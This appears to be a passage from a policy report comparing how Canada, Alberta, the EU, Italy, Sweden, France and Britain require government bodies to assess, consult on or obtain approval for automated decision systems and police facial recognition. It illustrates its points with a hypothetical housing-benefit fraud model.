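The secretariat published the first edition of the guide in January 2025, nearly five years after departments had to start complying with the directive. Earlier versions of the directive already required a review, but they allowed a department to publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead. The 2024 draft removed that option and required reviewers to look at the impact assessment and its supporting documents as well as the system.

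### Who can stop a system

Under the directive, nobody outside government can stop a system before launch. A reviewer may report a "major issue", which the guide says often requires substantial changes before the system can start. The report and the department's answer then go to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program, who may decide that the program needs the system anyway.

The strongest internal check is the Treasury Board's approval, which is required at Level IV. The board's members are ministers, most of whom run other departments, and they can refuse approval. But a system needs a raw score of about 127 out of 169 to reach that level, or about 150 if the department has earned the deduction. The board is also a committee of the cabinet, so it is not independent of the minister who wants the system.

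A ban would apply regardless of the score. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a list of unacceptable uses for a related directive, such as police action against a person based only on an AI prediction of crime. The government would write the list itself and could change it, but a department could no longer approve a banned use by assessing it favorably.

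Publication gives outsiders a different kind of influence. Canadian departments, unlike US agencies, must publish their assessments, so a journalist can compare a department's answers with what claimants report. But neither the earlier directive nor the 2024 draft sets a minimum period between publication and launch. A department can publish its assessment on Monday and start the system on Tuesday, and critics would then have to persuade it to withdraw a working system. The fourth review also proposed dropping the duty to release the source code of government-owned custom software, because no other federal rule still required it. That would make outside experts more dependent on departments' own descriptions of their systems.

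### Compliance

One aim of the fourth review was to "increase and verify departmental compliance", which suggests that the secretariat was not satisfied with what it knew about compliance. Officials proposed that the assistant deputy minister sign a summary of how the system meets the directive and send it to the secretariat before launch. The secretariat would then publish an overview every year. The current page on the assessment tool cites a reporting duty with the same number as the proposed one, so the government appears to have adopted the proposal.

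The new duty should make it easier to detect systems that departments have reported but not assessed. It will do less to expose a system that a department has wrongly treated as out of scope, because the same officials would not think to report it. The person responsible for the program also provides the signature. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, noted that the Canadian process relies on self-assessment, as do similar tools from Dubai and Ghana.

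Canadian departments do publish assessments of sensitive systems in practice, even in immigration, where the US record was weakest. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* includes one for facial recognition in the passport program, which the immigration department released in August 2025 and labeled as having a peer review. In 2023, the same department published an assessment of a tool that streamlines eligibility checks for work permits.

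Dividing the number of published assessments by the number of systems in the federal AI register would not give a compliance rate, because the two lists have different scopes. The register covers AI, while the directive also covers rule-based software without AI. Many uses of AI, such as spam filters and tools for drafting documents, need no assessment because they do not support decisions about clients. Other systems are exempt because they predate April 2020, remain in testing or belong to an institution outside the directive. A low ratio would therefore be weak evidence of a breach. A proper check would involve looking for an assessment of each registered system that supports decisions about clients, then searching separately for rule-based systems that the register omits.

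### The federal Privacy Commissioner

Canada does have an independent regulator for personal data in government, the Privacy Commissioner, who reports to Parliament instead of a minister. Under a separate procedure, Treasury Board policy requires departments to notify the Commissioner of planned systems that could affect Canadians' privacy and to send in their privacy impact assessments. These assessments cover the collection and use of personal information, while the Algorithmic Impact Assessment covers the automated decision, so the housing ministry would need both.

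The Commissioner can recommend changes, but the department may decline them. The advisory opinions of European data protection authorities are similarly non-binding. But those authorities also have corrective powers, and the Privacy Act, which governs federal institutions, gives the Commissioner none comparable. A department that ignores the advice therefore mainly risks criticism from the Commissioner and questions in Parliament.

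The directive gives the Commissioner almost no role. In the 2025 questionnaire, the Commissioner's office is one of 16 boxes that a department can tick under "internal consultees or partners", alongside communications services and human resources. This heading places the regulator within the federal administration. Under the scoring, a department can leave the whole consultation section empty and still earn its deduction. The secretariat does tell project teams to consult their own privacy officials, who can help them decide how to notify the Commissioner. Peer review should also follow the privacy assessment, so a reviewer may be able to see whether the department has completed one.

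Because the duty to assess privacy comes from policy rather than statute, the ministers who impose it can also weaken it. Privacy commissioners have repeatedly asked Parliament to write it into law, and the 2026 review of the Privacy Act considered making assessments mandatory by statute. A legal duty would give a court firmer grounds to intervene when a department skips the assessment. It would not make the Commissioner's recommendations binding unless Parliament added that power. It would also help little if departments could still wait until after launch to send the assessment.

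### Alberta's filing duty

Alberta has put part of this procedure into law. Under its Health Information Act, the bodies and professionals that hold patient records must prepare a privacy impact assessment for a new information system or practice that affects identifiable health information. They must submit it to the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner for review and comment before they put the system into use. A hospital that wanted to use software to rank patients from their records would not be able to avoid filing by rating its own risk as low, because the duty depends on the kind of information and the change to the system.

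Alberta extended statutory assessments to other public bodies with its Protection of Privacy Act, which came into force in June 2025. The act requires a public body to tell people if it will enter their information into an automated system that generates content or makes decisions, recommendations or predictions. The act's regulations determine when a public body must prepare a privacy impact assessment and when it must file one with the commissioner. A person may therefore be told about an automated system that the commissioner has not reviewed.

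The filing rule addresses the weakest point of the federal directive, which is that a department's own answers determine how much scrutiny it faces. If the housing ministry had to file its assessment with a commissioner regardless of its score, someone outside its control would have a chance to question the training records. The commissioner's queue may be longer, though, because a broad filing duty also covers many routine systems.

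## Consulting a regulator that advises: Article 36 of the GDPR

Article 36 of the GDPR, like Alberta's filing duty for health records, requires consultation with an independent regulator before launch. Unlike a hospital in Alberta, a European public body has to consult only if its own assessment indicates a high risk. That condition can be read in two ways, which can give opposite answers about whether the same system requires consultation.

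### The case for an adviser

A data protection authority hears about many systems through complaints, investigations and consultations, so its staff are more likely to recognize a familiar mistake than those of a welfare ministry, which might build one fraud model in a decade. With the housing model, an experienced reviewer would probably ask how the ministry had picked the cases in its training records. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for EU institutions and agencies, raised questions of this kind in 2021, when the EU's police agency, Europol, wanted to use machine learning to sort decrypted messages. In its *Opinion on a prior consultation requested by Europol*, the EDPS pointed out that Europol had not explained how it would avoid passing on biases from its own data, or whether a face-matching model's 99.8 percent accuracy on a standard set of photographs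 held for people of different ethnicities and ages.

Acting on such a question is easier before launch, when the ministry can draw a fairer sample and retrain the model at the expense of a few months' delay. After launch, it would also have to trace the households whose payments it had wrongly suspended, repay them and deal with their appeals. By then, senior officials' reputations may also depend on the system.

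Advice also leaves responsibility with the ministry, which knows what fraud costs and what happens to a family whose rent goes unpaid. If the regulator had to approve the model, the ministry could answer later complaints by pointing to the approval. It would also be more awkward for the regulator to investigate the system later, because finding that the model broke the law would expose its own mistake.

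Under Article 36, the authority that advises a ministry also enforces the GDPR and can ban the ministry's system, which may make officials less frank. A ministry that admits a weakness in its file gives the authority evidence against the system, and FRA's interviews suggest that some public bodies avoid consulting it for that reason.

Advice is weak mainly because a ministry can quietly ignore it. Article 36 does not require the ministry to reply to the regulator or explain why it rejected the advice, and neither has to publish anything. An outsider may therefore learn less about a European consultation than about a Canadian self-assessment, unless the regulator releases its opinion or someone obtains it through a freedom of information request.

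### The ministry's file

The procedure starts with the DPIA, which Article 35 requires for processing likely to result in a high risk. Such processing expressly includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The housing model would qualify even though an official confirms each suspension, because Article 35 does not require the decision to be fully automated. The ministry must ask its data protection officer, who monitors its compliance internally, for advice. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people affected.

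In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national regulators, announced a common template for DPIAs in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). According to a law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*, the template separates risks that arise from the processing as designed from risks of accidents and abnormal events. That distinction could help the housing ministry notice harms that occur when the system works as planned, which officials can easily overlook if they think of data risks mainly as hacking or lost files. The ministry would also have to record whether each safeguard is planned, partly in place or fully in place. Finally, it would reassess the remaining risk and approve the plan, approve it with conditions, reject it or refer it to the regulator.

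If the ministry refers the plan, *Article 36 Prior consultation* requires it to send the DPIA, the purposes and means of the processing, the safeguards and the contact details of its data protection officer. If several bodies are involved, the ministry must explain who is responsible for what. It must also supply anything else the regulator requests, which may be the most important duty for AI because the standard file need not contain the training data or any test results. The regulator could ask, for example, how often the model wrongly flags single parents compared with other households.

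Even a body with plenty of technical staff can give a regulator too little information. Europol's 2021 notification did not describe the processing operations, and the general description Europol sent separately was not detailed enough for the EDPS to understand their full effects. Among other things, the EDPS could not tell whether Europol would retrain the models, or what would happen if it had trained them on incorrect data.

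### Two readings of the trigger

Under Article 36, the ministry must consult if its DPIA shows that the plan would carry a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Read literally, this means the ministry must judge the system's risk as if it had no safeguards.

Regulators read the wording differently. Ireland's Data Protection Commission repeats it, but explains that "in practical terms" a body must consult if high risks remain after its safeguards. Greece's data protection authority, the HDPA, takes the same view, citing Recitals 84 and 94 in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, which refer to a high risk that the deploying body cannot adequately mitigate.

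The readings can differ widely when applied to the housing model. Suppose the ministry rates the severity and likelihood of a wrongful suspension from 1 to 4 each, multiplies the two ratings, and treats any result of 9 or more as high risk. The GDPR does not prescribe a scale, and these figures are invented.

| Situation | Severity | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 4 | 3 | 12 (high) |
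| An official confirms each suspension, by the ministry's estimate | 4 | 1 | 4 (not high) |
| An official confirms each suspension but nearly always follows the score | 4 | 3 | 12 (high) |

The ministry must consult on the literal reading, because the risk without safeguards is 12, but on the residual reading it relies on its own estimate of 4 and does not consult. If officials nearly always follow the score, the safeguard has failed and the true residual risk is also 12. The ministry should then consult on either reading, but it does not know that the safeguard has failed.

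The choice between the readings therefore matters most when a deploying body overrates its safeguards. Under the residual reading, if the ministry wrongly believes that the official's check works, it would not send the file to a regulator who might have noticed the mistake. The literal reading would require the ministry to consult even if the check works and consultation is unnecessary. The skewed training records would not trigger consultation under either reading, because the ministry has not found the problem, but a regulator that received the file for another reason could still ask about them.

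The wording of Article 36 supports the literal reading, and in EU law a recital cannot override an article. Article 36 also provides for advice where the deploying body has "insufficiently identified or mitigated the risk". This fits a procedure in which regulators receive plans from bodies that wrongly believe they have dealt with the risk, but it could also describe a ministry that admits one risk and misses another.

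The structure of the law favors the residual reading. A DPIA is required only when a high risk is likely, so on the literal reading almost every required DPIA would go to the regulator, and Article 36 would have almost no threshold of its own. The words "in the absence of measures" can also mean that the ministry has no measures that would reduce the risk.

A parallel law for EU institutions, Regulation 2018/1725, also supports the residual reading. Its Article 40 requires consultation if the risk would be high without safeguards and the institution believes it cannot reduce the risk by reasonable means. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of amendments to the GDPR and other laws, notes that the Court of Justice interprets provisions alike where the two laws follow the same principles. Still, it is odd that lawmakers left the second condition out of the GDPR.

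The residual reading has prevailed in practice because the regulators who apply it also handle the requests. In Greece, for example, a request must describe the residual high risks in detail, so a ministry that followed the literal wording and believed it had dealt with every risk would have none to describe.

### The deadline

The regulator has up to eight weeks from receiving the request to give its advice. It may add six weeks if the plan is complex, but it must tell the ministry about the extension and the reasons for it within a month of receiving the request. If the housing ministry's request arrived on 1 March, the advice would be due by 26 April, or by 7 June with an extension.

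The regulator may also pause the deadline while it waits for information it has requested. If the ministry took 30 days to produce its training records, the extended deadline would move to 7 July, so the delay depends partly on how complete the ministry's file is. A regulator can also choose not to pause. When Europol asked for urgent treatment in 2021, the EDPS agreed not to pause its deadline, which was two months at the time. It based its opinion on the information Europol had sent by then.

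Article 36 requires consultation "prior to processing" but does not expressly forbid a ministry to start while the regulator is still reviewing the file. Launching during the review would defeat the purpose of consultation, and a regulator could well treat it as a breach.

AI also raises the question of when processing begins. The EDPS held that Europol had to consult it about training, testing and validating models on operational personal data, as well as about using them. If national regulators took the same view, the housing ministry would have to consult before it trained a model on ten years of investigations. That would be the best time to learn that the records are skewed, but the regulator would have no test results to examine yet. The ministry might need to consult again if testing revealed a new high risk.

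### Advice backed by powers

The regulator has to send written advice only if it believes the planned processing would infringe the GDPR. It may comment on a lawful but unwise plan, but Article 36 does not require it to. The housing model's bias would probably give the regulator legal grounds for written advice, because the GDPR requires public bodies to process personal data fairly.

When answering the request, the regulator may also use any of its Article 58 powers, including audits and corrective powers. If a ministry reads that its model is unlawful and launches it unchanged, the regulator has a strong case for an order, because the ministry can no longer say it was unaware of the problem.

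Fines are a less certain threat, because each member state decides whether, and how far, its regulator may fine public bodies. Failing to consult when Article 36 requires it is itself a breach, for which a company can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A ban is the more serious threat to a ministry, because it would stop the system and be hard to hide from the public.

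If the regulator has not replied by the deadline, the ministry cannot tell whether the regulator found no breach or fell behind. The ministry may then start the project, but at its own risk, because the lack of a reply does not count as approval. This keeps a slow regulator from blocking a useful project, but it leaves claimants exposed to a harmful project until somebody opens an investigation.

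### Draft laws and national authorisation

Article 36(4) separately requires governments to consult the regulator when preparing legislation, or rules based on legislation, that relates to the processing of personal data. This duty does not depend on a finding of high risk. In Britain, which kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Guidance on the application of Article 36(4)* extends the duty to statutory codes of practice and statutory guidance. It tells officials to consult the ICO while a proposal can still change and recommends allowing at least 12 weeks. The government must take the ICO's advice into account but does not have to follow it.

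Suppose the housing ministry needs a new law to combine its records with tax data. Under Article 36(4), the government would have to consult the regulator about the bill. If the ministry built its scoring model under that law three years later, Article 36(4) would not apply again, because there would be no new legislation. The ministry would have to consult about the model only if its DPIA met the condition in Article 36(1).

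Article 35(10) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* lets a public body skip the DPIA if the law regulates the specific processing and the government already assessed that processing when it adopted the law. Member states can still require a new assessment. If they do not, the regulator could be consulted on a detailed fraud-scoring bill but not on the finished model. At the bill stage, it could object to scoring claimants, but it could not find flaws in training data that nobody had collected yet.

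If a member state uses its option under Article 36(5) to require the regulator's authorisation, the duty to obtain it can apply regardless of what the deploying body's DPIA concludes. That body can therefore lose control over whether it must go to the regulator, as well as its freedom to reject the regulator's advice.

### Police forces and EU bodies

Police forces and EU institutions have their own versions of prior consultation, with different triggers and deadlines.

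| Rule | Deploying bodies | Trigger | Time for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 36 | Most public bodies, and companies | High risk in the body's own DPIA | 8 weeks, plus 6 |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 28 | Police and other law enforcement bodies in the EU | New filing system, with a high risk in the DPIA or a high-risk type of processing | 6 weeks, plus 1 month |
| UK Data Protection Act 2018, section 65 | Law enforcement bodies in the UK | New filing system, with a high risk in the DPIA | 6 weeks, plus 1 month |
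| Regulation 2018/1725, Article 40 | EU institutions and agencies, for general processing | High risk in the DPIA that the body believes it cannot reasonably reduce | 8 weeks, plus 6 |

The directive's second trigger could require consultation on a new database for live facial recognition even if the police force rated the risk as low, because the regulator could argue that this type of processing is high-risk. Article 28 also lets the regulator publish a list of operations that require consultation, so it can decide in advance that a whole class of systems needs it.

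Section 65 of the British act contains neither the second trigger nor the power to make a list, so a British force that judges its risk low has no duty to consult under that section. A bill that lapsed in 2024 would have weakened the rule further by making consultation voluntary.

Both police rules apply only to new filing systems, meaning new structured sets of personal data. A force that runs a new prediction model on an existing database could argue that it has not created a new filing system. If the model stores a risk score for every person, the regulator might answer that the scores form one. Requiring consultation for new methods of analysis would be more useful for AI, since much of the danger comes from using existing records in new ways.

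The rules for Europol in 2021 came closer to that, requiring consultation for certain sensitive data and for types of processing with specific risks, in particular those using new technologies. A recital excluded individual operational projects but included new IT systems and substantial changes to them. Europol's models supported a single investigation, but the EDPS decided that machine learning substantially changed how the agency processed large amounts of data, so consultation was compulsory. Article 90 of Regulation 2018/1725 now sets a separate consultation rule for the operational data of EU law enforcement agencies, with two triggers like those in Article 28 of the directive.

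### What the Digital Omnibus would change

As of early December 2026, Articles 35 and 36 are still in force unamended. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, talks between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament also agrees on a position. On 19 November, LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), an appeal from a coalition that includes civil society groups, trade unions and academics, urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification.

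The governments' draft of May 2026 would amend Article 35 but not Article 36. At present each national regulator must list the kinds of processing that require a DPIA and may list kinds that do not. Under the draft, the EDPB would publish both lists for the whole EU, together with a common template and method for the assessment. The Commission had proposed that the EDPB prepare the lists and the Commission review and adopt them. The Council of the EU gave the power to adopt them to the EDPB, so the regulators would control the lists.

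The change could still affect prior consultation, because Article 36 depends on the result of a DPIA. If a kind of processing appeared on the exempt list, a public body would have no DPIA to show a high risk, and so no duty to consult under Article 36(1). *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from the European digital rights network EDRi, warns that wider exemptions could reduce the role of prior consultation and shift risk assessment toward internal processes. How serious this is depends on what the EDPB puts on the lists. The EDPB could also help claimants by listing benefit fraud scoring as processing that always needs a DPIA, which would bind countries whose own lists omit it.

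Police forces would have to wait for any equivalent change. The May draft leaves the Law Enforcement Directive to a later law.

### Review committees in Australia

Australia also uses expert advice on risky government AI, but its review committees are part of government. Since 2022, New South Wales has required its agencies to assess their own AI projects under a state framework, and high-risk projects go to an AI review committee. In its November 2025 AI plan for the public service, the federal government announced a committee for high-risk uses. Both committees are advisory, so the agency remains responsible for deciding whether to deploy.

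Such a committee can include outside specialists and may know more about machine learning than a privacy regulator does. It could question the housing ministry's training records just as well as a data protection authority could. But it depends on the government for its members and mandate, and it has no corrective powers, so it could not order changes or ban the model if the ministry rejected its advice.

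## Requiring the regulator's approval

Under prior authorisation, the housing ministry could not start without the regulator's approval. Few laws give an outside body that much power over a government's own systems. The EU's AI Act requires such approval for a few uses of AI by police and migration authorities. Sweden, France and Italy once had binding review that covered far more of the public sector, but all three gave it up.

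### The case for a veto

A ministry that has paid for a fraud model and promised savings is a poor judge of the model's risks. Even honest officials may read a doubtful test result generously after two years of work on the project. If the regulator's opinion is only advisory, those officials still make the final decision. Many countries give the police less discretion over house searches, requiring detectives to get a warrant from a judge even though they usually know the case better than the judge does.

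Some harm is also hard to undo. Suppose the housing model suspends support for 1,000 households a month and is wrong about one in ten. If the regulator needs six months to investigate and order a halt, 600 households wrongly lose their support. Back payments will not return a flat to a family that has lost it, and the family had no way to opt out of the model. Under an authorisation rule, the regulator would spend those six months investigating before launch. The ministry would miss some fraud during that time, but it could recover part of the money later, and taxpayers would share the rest of the loss.

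Requiring authorisation also gives the ministry a reason to find problems itself. In 2021 the EDPS advised Europol even though Europol's file was incomplete, but a regulator with a veto could refuse approval until the file was complete. The housing ministry would then have good reason to measure how often its model wrongly flags single parents before applying for approval.

This argument works only if the deploying body cannot avoid the veto by rating its own risk as low. Lawmakers can prevent that by naming the uses that need approval, as they did for live facial recognition.

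### Live facial recognition

Article 5 of the AI Act bans the police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. These systems recognize people at a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. Police may use them to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The other two exceptions are preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, the member state must have passed a law that allows the use.

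Under Article 5(3), the police need separate approval for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority, whose decision is binding. The police submit a reasoned request, and the court or authority may approve it only if the evidence shows the use is necessary and proportionate. The court or authority must also limit the period, the area and the people sought to what is strictly necessary. If a child disappeared at a railway station, a judge could approve a two-day search for that child's face on the station's cameras, but not permanent scanning for everyone on a wanted list.

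In a justified emergency, the police may start a search before requesting approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. Article 5(3) sets no deadline for the decision, so how long a search can run without approval depends on national law and how quickly the court decides.

Before live use, the police must also assess its effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although in an emergency they may register it later. Unless national law makes the data protection authority the approving body, it has no veto and only receives a notification of each use. A judge is well placed to decide whether the search for the child is justified, but is less likely to know whether the software misidentifies some ethnic groups more often than others, which is the kind of question the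 EDPS put to Europol.

### Later searches and checks on the product

Police can also run recorded footage through the same kind of software days or weeks later. Article 26(10) requires approval when they use a high-risk system in this way to search for a particular suspect or convicted person. They must get approval beforehand or request it within 48 hours, and a refusal again means they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search.

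This check is weaker than the one for live use. The approving body may be an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review, but Article 26(10) does not require it to be independent. Police also need no approval for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. For example, if a shop camera films an unknown burglar, officers may search for a matching face without approval.

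Article 43(1) provides for a check on the product instead of the individual search. A company that makes a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities may have to submit its technical documentation and quality controls to a market surveillance authority, the kind of regulator that enforces the AI Act. For these systems, each member state must give that role to its data protection authority or another body that meets similar conditions of independence. A company that has to go through this check may not put the system on the market without the authority's certificate.

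The company can often avoid this assessment by fully applying the relevant harmonised standards, which are European technical standards officially recognised under the AI Act. It may then assess the system itself. Makers of the other high-risk systems in Annex III assess their own systems whether or not they apply such standards. Those systems include lie detectors for asylum interviews and software that estimates whether someone will reoffend. If the housing ministry built its own fraud model and the model counted as high-risk, the ministry would be both maker and user, and would confirm its own compliance.

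Under Article 27, the ministry would also have to assess the model's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who could suffer harm, how staff will oversee the system and what the ministry will do if something goes wrong. The ministry must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but it does not have to wait for a reply, and the authority does not have to send one. The notification duty that EU lawmakers dropped from data protection law worked in much the same way.

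### What applies now

Most of these rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Most of the high-risk rules had been due to apply six days later. AKOS says the rules for the systems in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027.

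| Provision | What it covers | Who decides | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(3) | Live biometric identification by police in public places | A court or independent administrative authority | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Article 26(10) | Later biometric searches for a suspect or convicted person | A court or administrative authority | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 43(1) | Some biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum | A market surveillance authority | In practice from 2 December 2027 |
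| Article 27 | Most high-risk systems that public bodies use | The public body, which notifies the authority | From 2 December 2027 |

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply if they were already on the market when the high-risk rules began to apply. An agency that buys a system before December 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before the new requirements applied to it.

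### Italy's police decree

National law can weaken approval for live use, as it does in Italy. In June 2026, the Italian government sent parliament a draft decree on police AI, published in Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). Its first article says the rules on policing add no duties beyond those in the AI Act, although the Act allows member states to adopt stricter rules on biometric identification.

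Micozzi's *Relazione per l'audizione*, a lawyer's memo for a parliamentary hearing, describes the procedure for preventing threats and finding missing people or victims. A provincial police chief or another senior officer asks the district's chief prosecutor for approval. The prosecutor must specify the people sought, the area, the database and the duration, which may not exceed 15 days. Prosecutors can extend it by further 15-day periods. *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni nell'ambito del parere sull'A.G. n. 418*, a submission from the digital rights coalition Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali, objected that the draft set no limit on the number of extensions.

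In urgent cases, the police may start after merely telling the prosecutor, even orally. They then have 24 hours to apply for approval, and the prosecutor has another 24 hours to decide. If the police switched on the cameras at a railway station at 3 p.m. on Saturday, the decision might not come until 3 p.m. on Monday. If the prosecutor refused, the police would have to stop and delete the data, and could not use the results. But officers might already have stopped and questioned people because of a false match.

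The AI Act also allows an urgent start, but the Italian draft is stricter in that it gives the prosecutor a deadline. An earlier version gave the police 12 hours to apply, according to Padella's critical essay *AI Act all'italiana* (2026). The draft that went to parliament gave them 24.

The choice of a prosecutor could also be challenged. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), an Estonian case about phone records, the Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation and brings the charges is not neutral enough to authorise access to the data. Italy then moved decisions on access to phone records from prosecutors to judges. The government could answer that a search for a missing child is not a prosecution and that Italian prosecutors are independent of ministers. But the draft requires a judge when police use the same technology in a criminal investigation.

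| Use in the June draft | Who approves | Longest urgent use before a decision | Role of the Garante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, to prevent a threat or find a missing person or victim | Prosecutor | 48 hours | Notified afterwards |
| Live, in a criminal investigation | Judge | 72 hours | Notified afterwards |
| First identification from recordings after a crime at a venue or event | No approval for each search | No limit needed | Consulted in advance about the system |

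The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had its weakest role in live identification, where an error can affect someone within minutes. Padella reported that the police could delay even the notification by three months, then by another three, for reasons of secrecy. The coalition's submission pointed out that the Interior Ministry would set the minimum accuracy and operating thresholds for live systems by its own decree. Those thresholds affect how many innocent people the software flags, so the ministry in charge of the police would decide how many errors are acceptable.

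The cabinet gave the decree final approval on 4 August 2026, according to ANCE's meeting summary, *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026). The final text was not yet public the next day, and press reports differed on how much had changed. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) described a new double check by prosecutor and judge. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026), citing the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, reported that the procedure for switching on the software was unchanged, including the oral notice. The deputy justice minister said only that control would pass through prosecutors and judges "in a differentiated way". The June draft already fitted that description, so his statement is not evidence that a judge now approves preventive searches.

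The government did amend another part of the decree after a warning from the EU, as Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reported. The draft would have let police extract biometric data from the faces of everyone entering certain venues and events, before any crime, and keep the data for seven days. According to il Giornale, police may now keep the images for seven days but may process the faces only after a crime.

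A companion decree, which the cabinet approved the same day, sets out the Garante's powers over AI in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. The Garante had asked for responsibility for high-risk AI in general, but the June drafts proposed giving it to two agencies whose heads the government appoints. The companion decree may therefore give Italy the independent assessor that the AI Act requires for police biometrics, though the urgency clause would still let live searches begin without one.

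### Sweden's licences

Sweden's Data Act of 1973, the first national data protection law, required a licence for most computerized registers of personal data. A new regulator, the Data Inspection Board, granted the licence if it saw no reason to expect an undue intrusion into people's privacy. It could also impose conditions on what the register contained and how its owner used the data.

The board could not veto the state's most important registers. If the government or parliament decided to create a register, it needed only an opinion from the board. Applicants could also appeal to the government if the board refused them a licence. If the housing ministry had persuaded the cabinet to create its fraud register, the board could have advised against the register but not stopped it.

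Sweden gave up licensing mainly because there were too many registers. Lawmakers had written the act when few organizations owned a computer, and the board had to handle more and more files, though it refused few. From 1982, parliament limited the licence requirement to more sensitive registers. The Personal Data Act of 1998, which implemented the EU's 1995 data protection directive, replaced licensing with general rules, notification and inspections. The government could still require an advance check of especially risky processing.

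There is little evidence on whether people's data became less safe as a result, because the internet spread during the same years and no comparable group of registers stayed under the old rules. Sweden's experience is therefore better evidence about workload than about harm. It weakens the case for a veto over every database much more than the case for a veto over a short list of police systems.

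### France's published opinions

Under France's data protection act of 1978, a public body that wanted to process personal data by computer generally needed either a law or a regulation adopted after an opinion from the CNIL, the French data protection authority. If the opinion was unfavorable, the government could go ahead only by a decree approved by the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser. This gave the CNIL something close to a veto, because a minister could not overrule it alone. But if the CNIL did not respond within two months, or four with an extension, the law treated its opinion as favorable.

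Parliament removed this protection in August 2004. For files on state security, defense, public security and crime, ministers now had only to obtain a reasoned opinion from the CNIL and publish it with the decision. If a file contained sensitive data, the Conseil d'État had to examine the decree, but ministers no longer needed its consent to proceed after an unfavorable opinion from the CNIL. The reform also gave the CNIL the power to authorise certain other risky processing, including some by companies.

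The official reason was to implement the 1995 directive, which treated public and private bodies more alike and focused advance checks on risky processing. That explains the end of routine review for ordinary administrative files but not the change for police files, since the directive did not apply to public security or criminal law. The change did have some support within the CNIL. Alex Türk, who steered the bill through the Senate, was a member and became its president in 2004.

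Two later cases suggest what the CNIL lost and what publication achieved. In 2008, the government created Edvige, an intelligence file that could cover people active in politics or trade unions and children from the age of 13. The CNIL had expressed reservations but could not block the decree. After a large public campaign, the government withdrew it within months, then created narrower replacement files the following year. In 2016, the government put the passport and identity card data of about 60 million people into a single database, again despite the CNIL's reservations, and kept it.

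Neither case proves that the old rule would have stopped the file, since the Conseil d'État might have sided with the government. Under the old rule, the veto also had little effect when the police ran a system without waiting for the procedure to end. They operated STIC, a national file of suspects and victims, for years before a decree gave it a legal basis in 2001.

### Italy's repeal of 2021

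Italy used the option in Article 36(5) of the GDPR to give the Garante binding power over high-risk processing in the public interest. A provision added to the Italian privacy code in 2018 let the Garante prescribe safeguards on its own initiative, and the public body had to adopt them. In June 2020, for example, the Garante authorised the government's Covid-19 contact tracing app, Immuni, on conditions. The health ministry had to tell users that an alert did not always mean a real risk of infection, and had to let them switch the app off temporarily.

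The government repealed the provision in October 2021 through an emergency decree that also raised the permitted number of spectators in theaters and stadiums. It presented the repeal as a simplification that would help public bodies carry out projects under Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan. The same decree made it easier for public bodies to process personal data without a specific law and gave the Garante 30 days to issue opinions on measures connected with the plan.

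The Garante kept its role under Article 36 and its corrective powers, so it could still ban an unlawful system. But it could no longer impose safeguards in advance without first establishing a breach. There is no good measure of how many public systems became riskier as a result, and one would be hard to construct because for five years the Garante could still intervene by other means.

When Parliament converted the emergency decree into law in December 2021, it confirmed the end of the Garante's broad power to impose conditions but gave it a narrow veto over facial recognition, which had already alarmed the public. The law suspended the use of facial recognition cameras in public places and allowed police to use them only with a favorable opinion from the Garante, which had objected to the police's SARI system that spring. Courts and prosecutors were exempt. Parliament first set the suspension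 to end in 2023 and later extended it to the end of 2025.

### A British proposal for certification

In *Technology Rules?* (2022), the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee recommended a national body with a statutory basis to test new technologies for policing and criminal justice against minimum scientific standards. No police force could deploy a tool without the body's certificate, and tools already in use would need one after a transition period. Forces could still choose among the certified products.

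Certification would have spared more than 40 police forces in England and Wales from each evaluating the same software. It would have covered far more than Article 43(1) of the AI Act, which applies only to biometric systems and often lets the maker assess its own system. But a certificate could not settle every question, because a face-matching tool that works well on passport photographs may fail on dark street footage, and a force can use an accurate tool for a bad purpose.

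The government rejected compulsory certification in June 2022. It said that police technology already had adequate legal safeguards and oversight, and that certification could be costly and create false confidence. The concern about false confidence is fair if police forces treat a certificate as permission for any use. It is a weaker argument against a minimum standard, because without one a force must rely on its own tests or the seller's claims.

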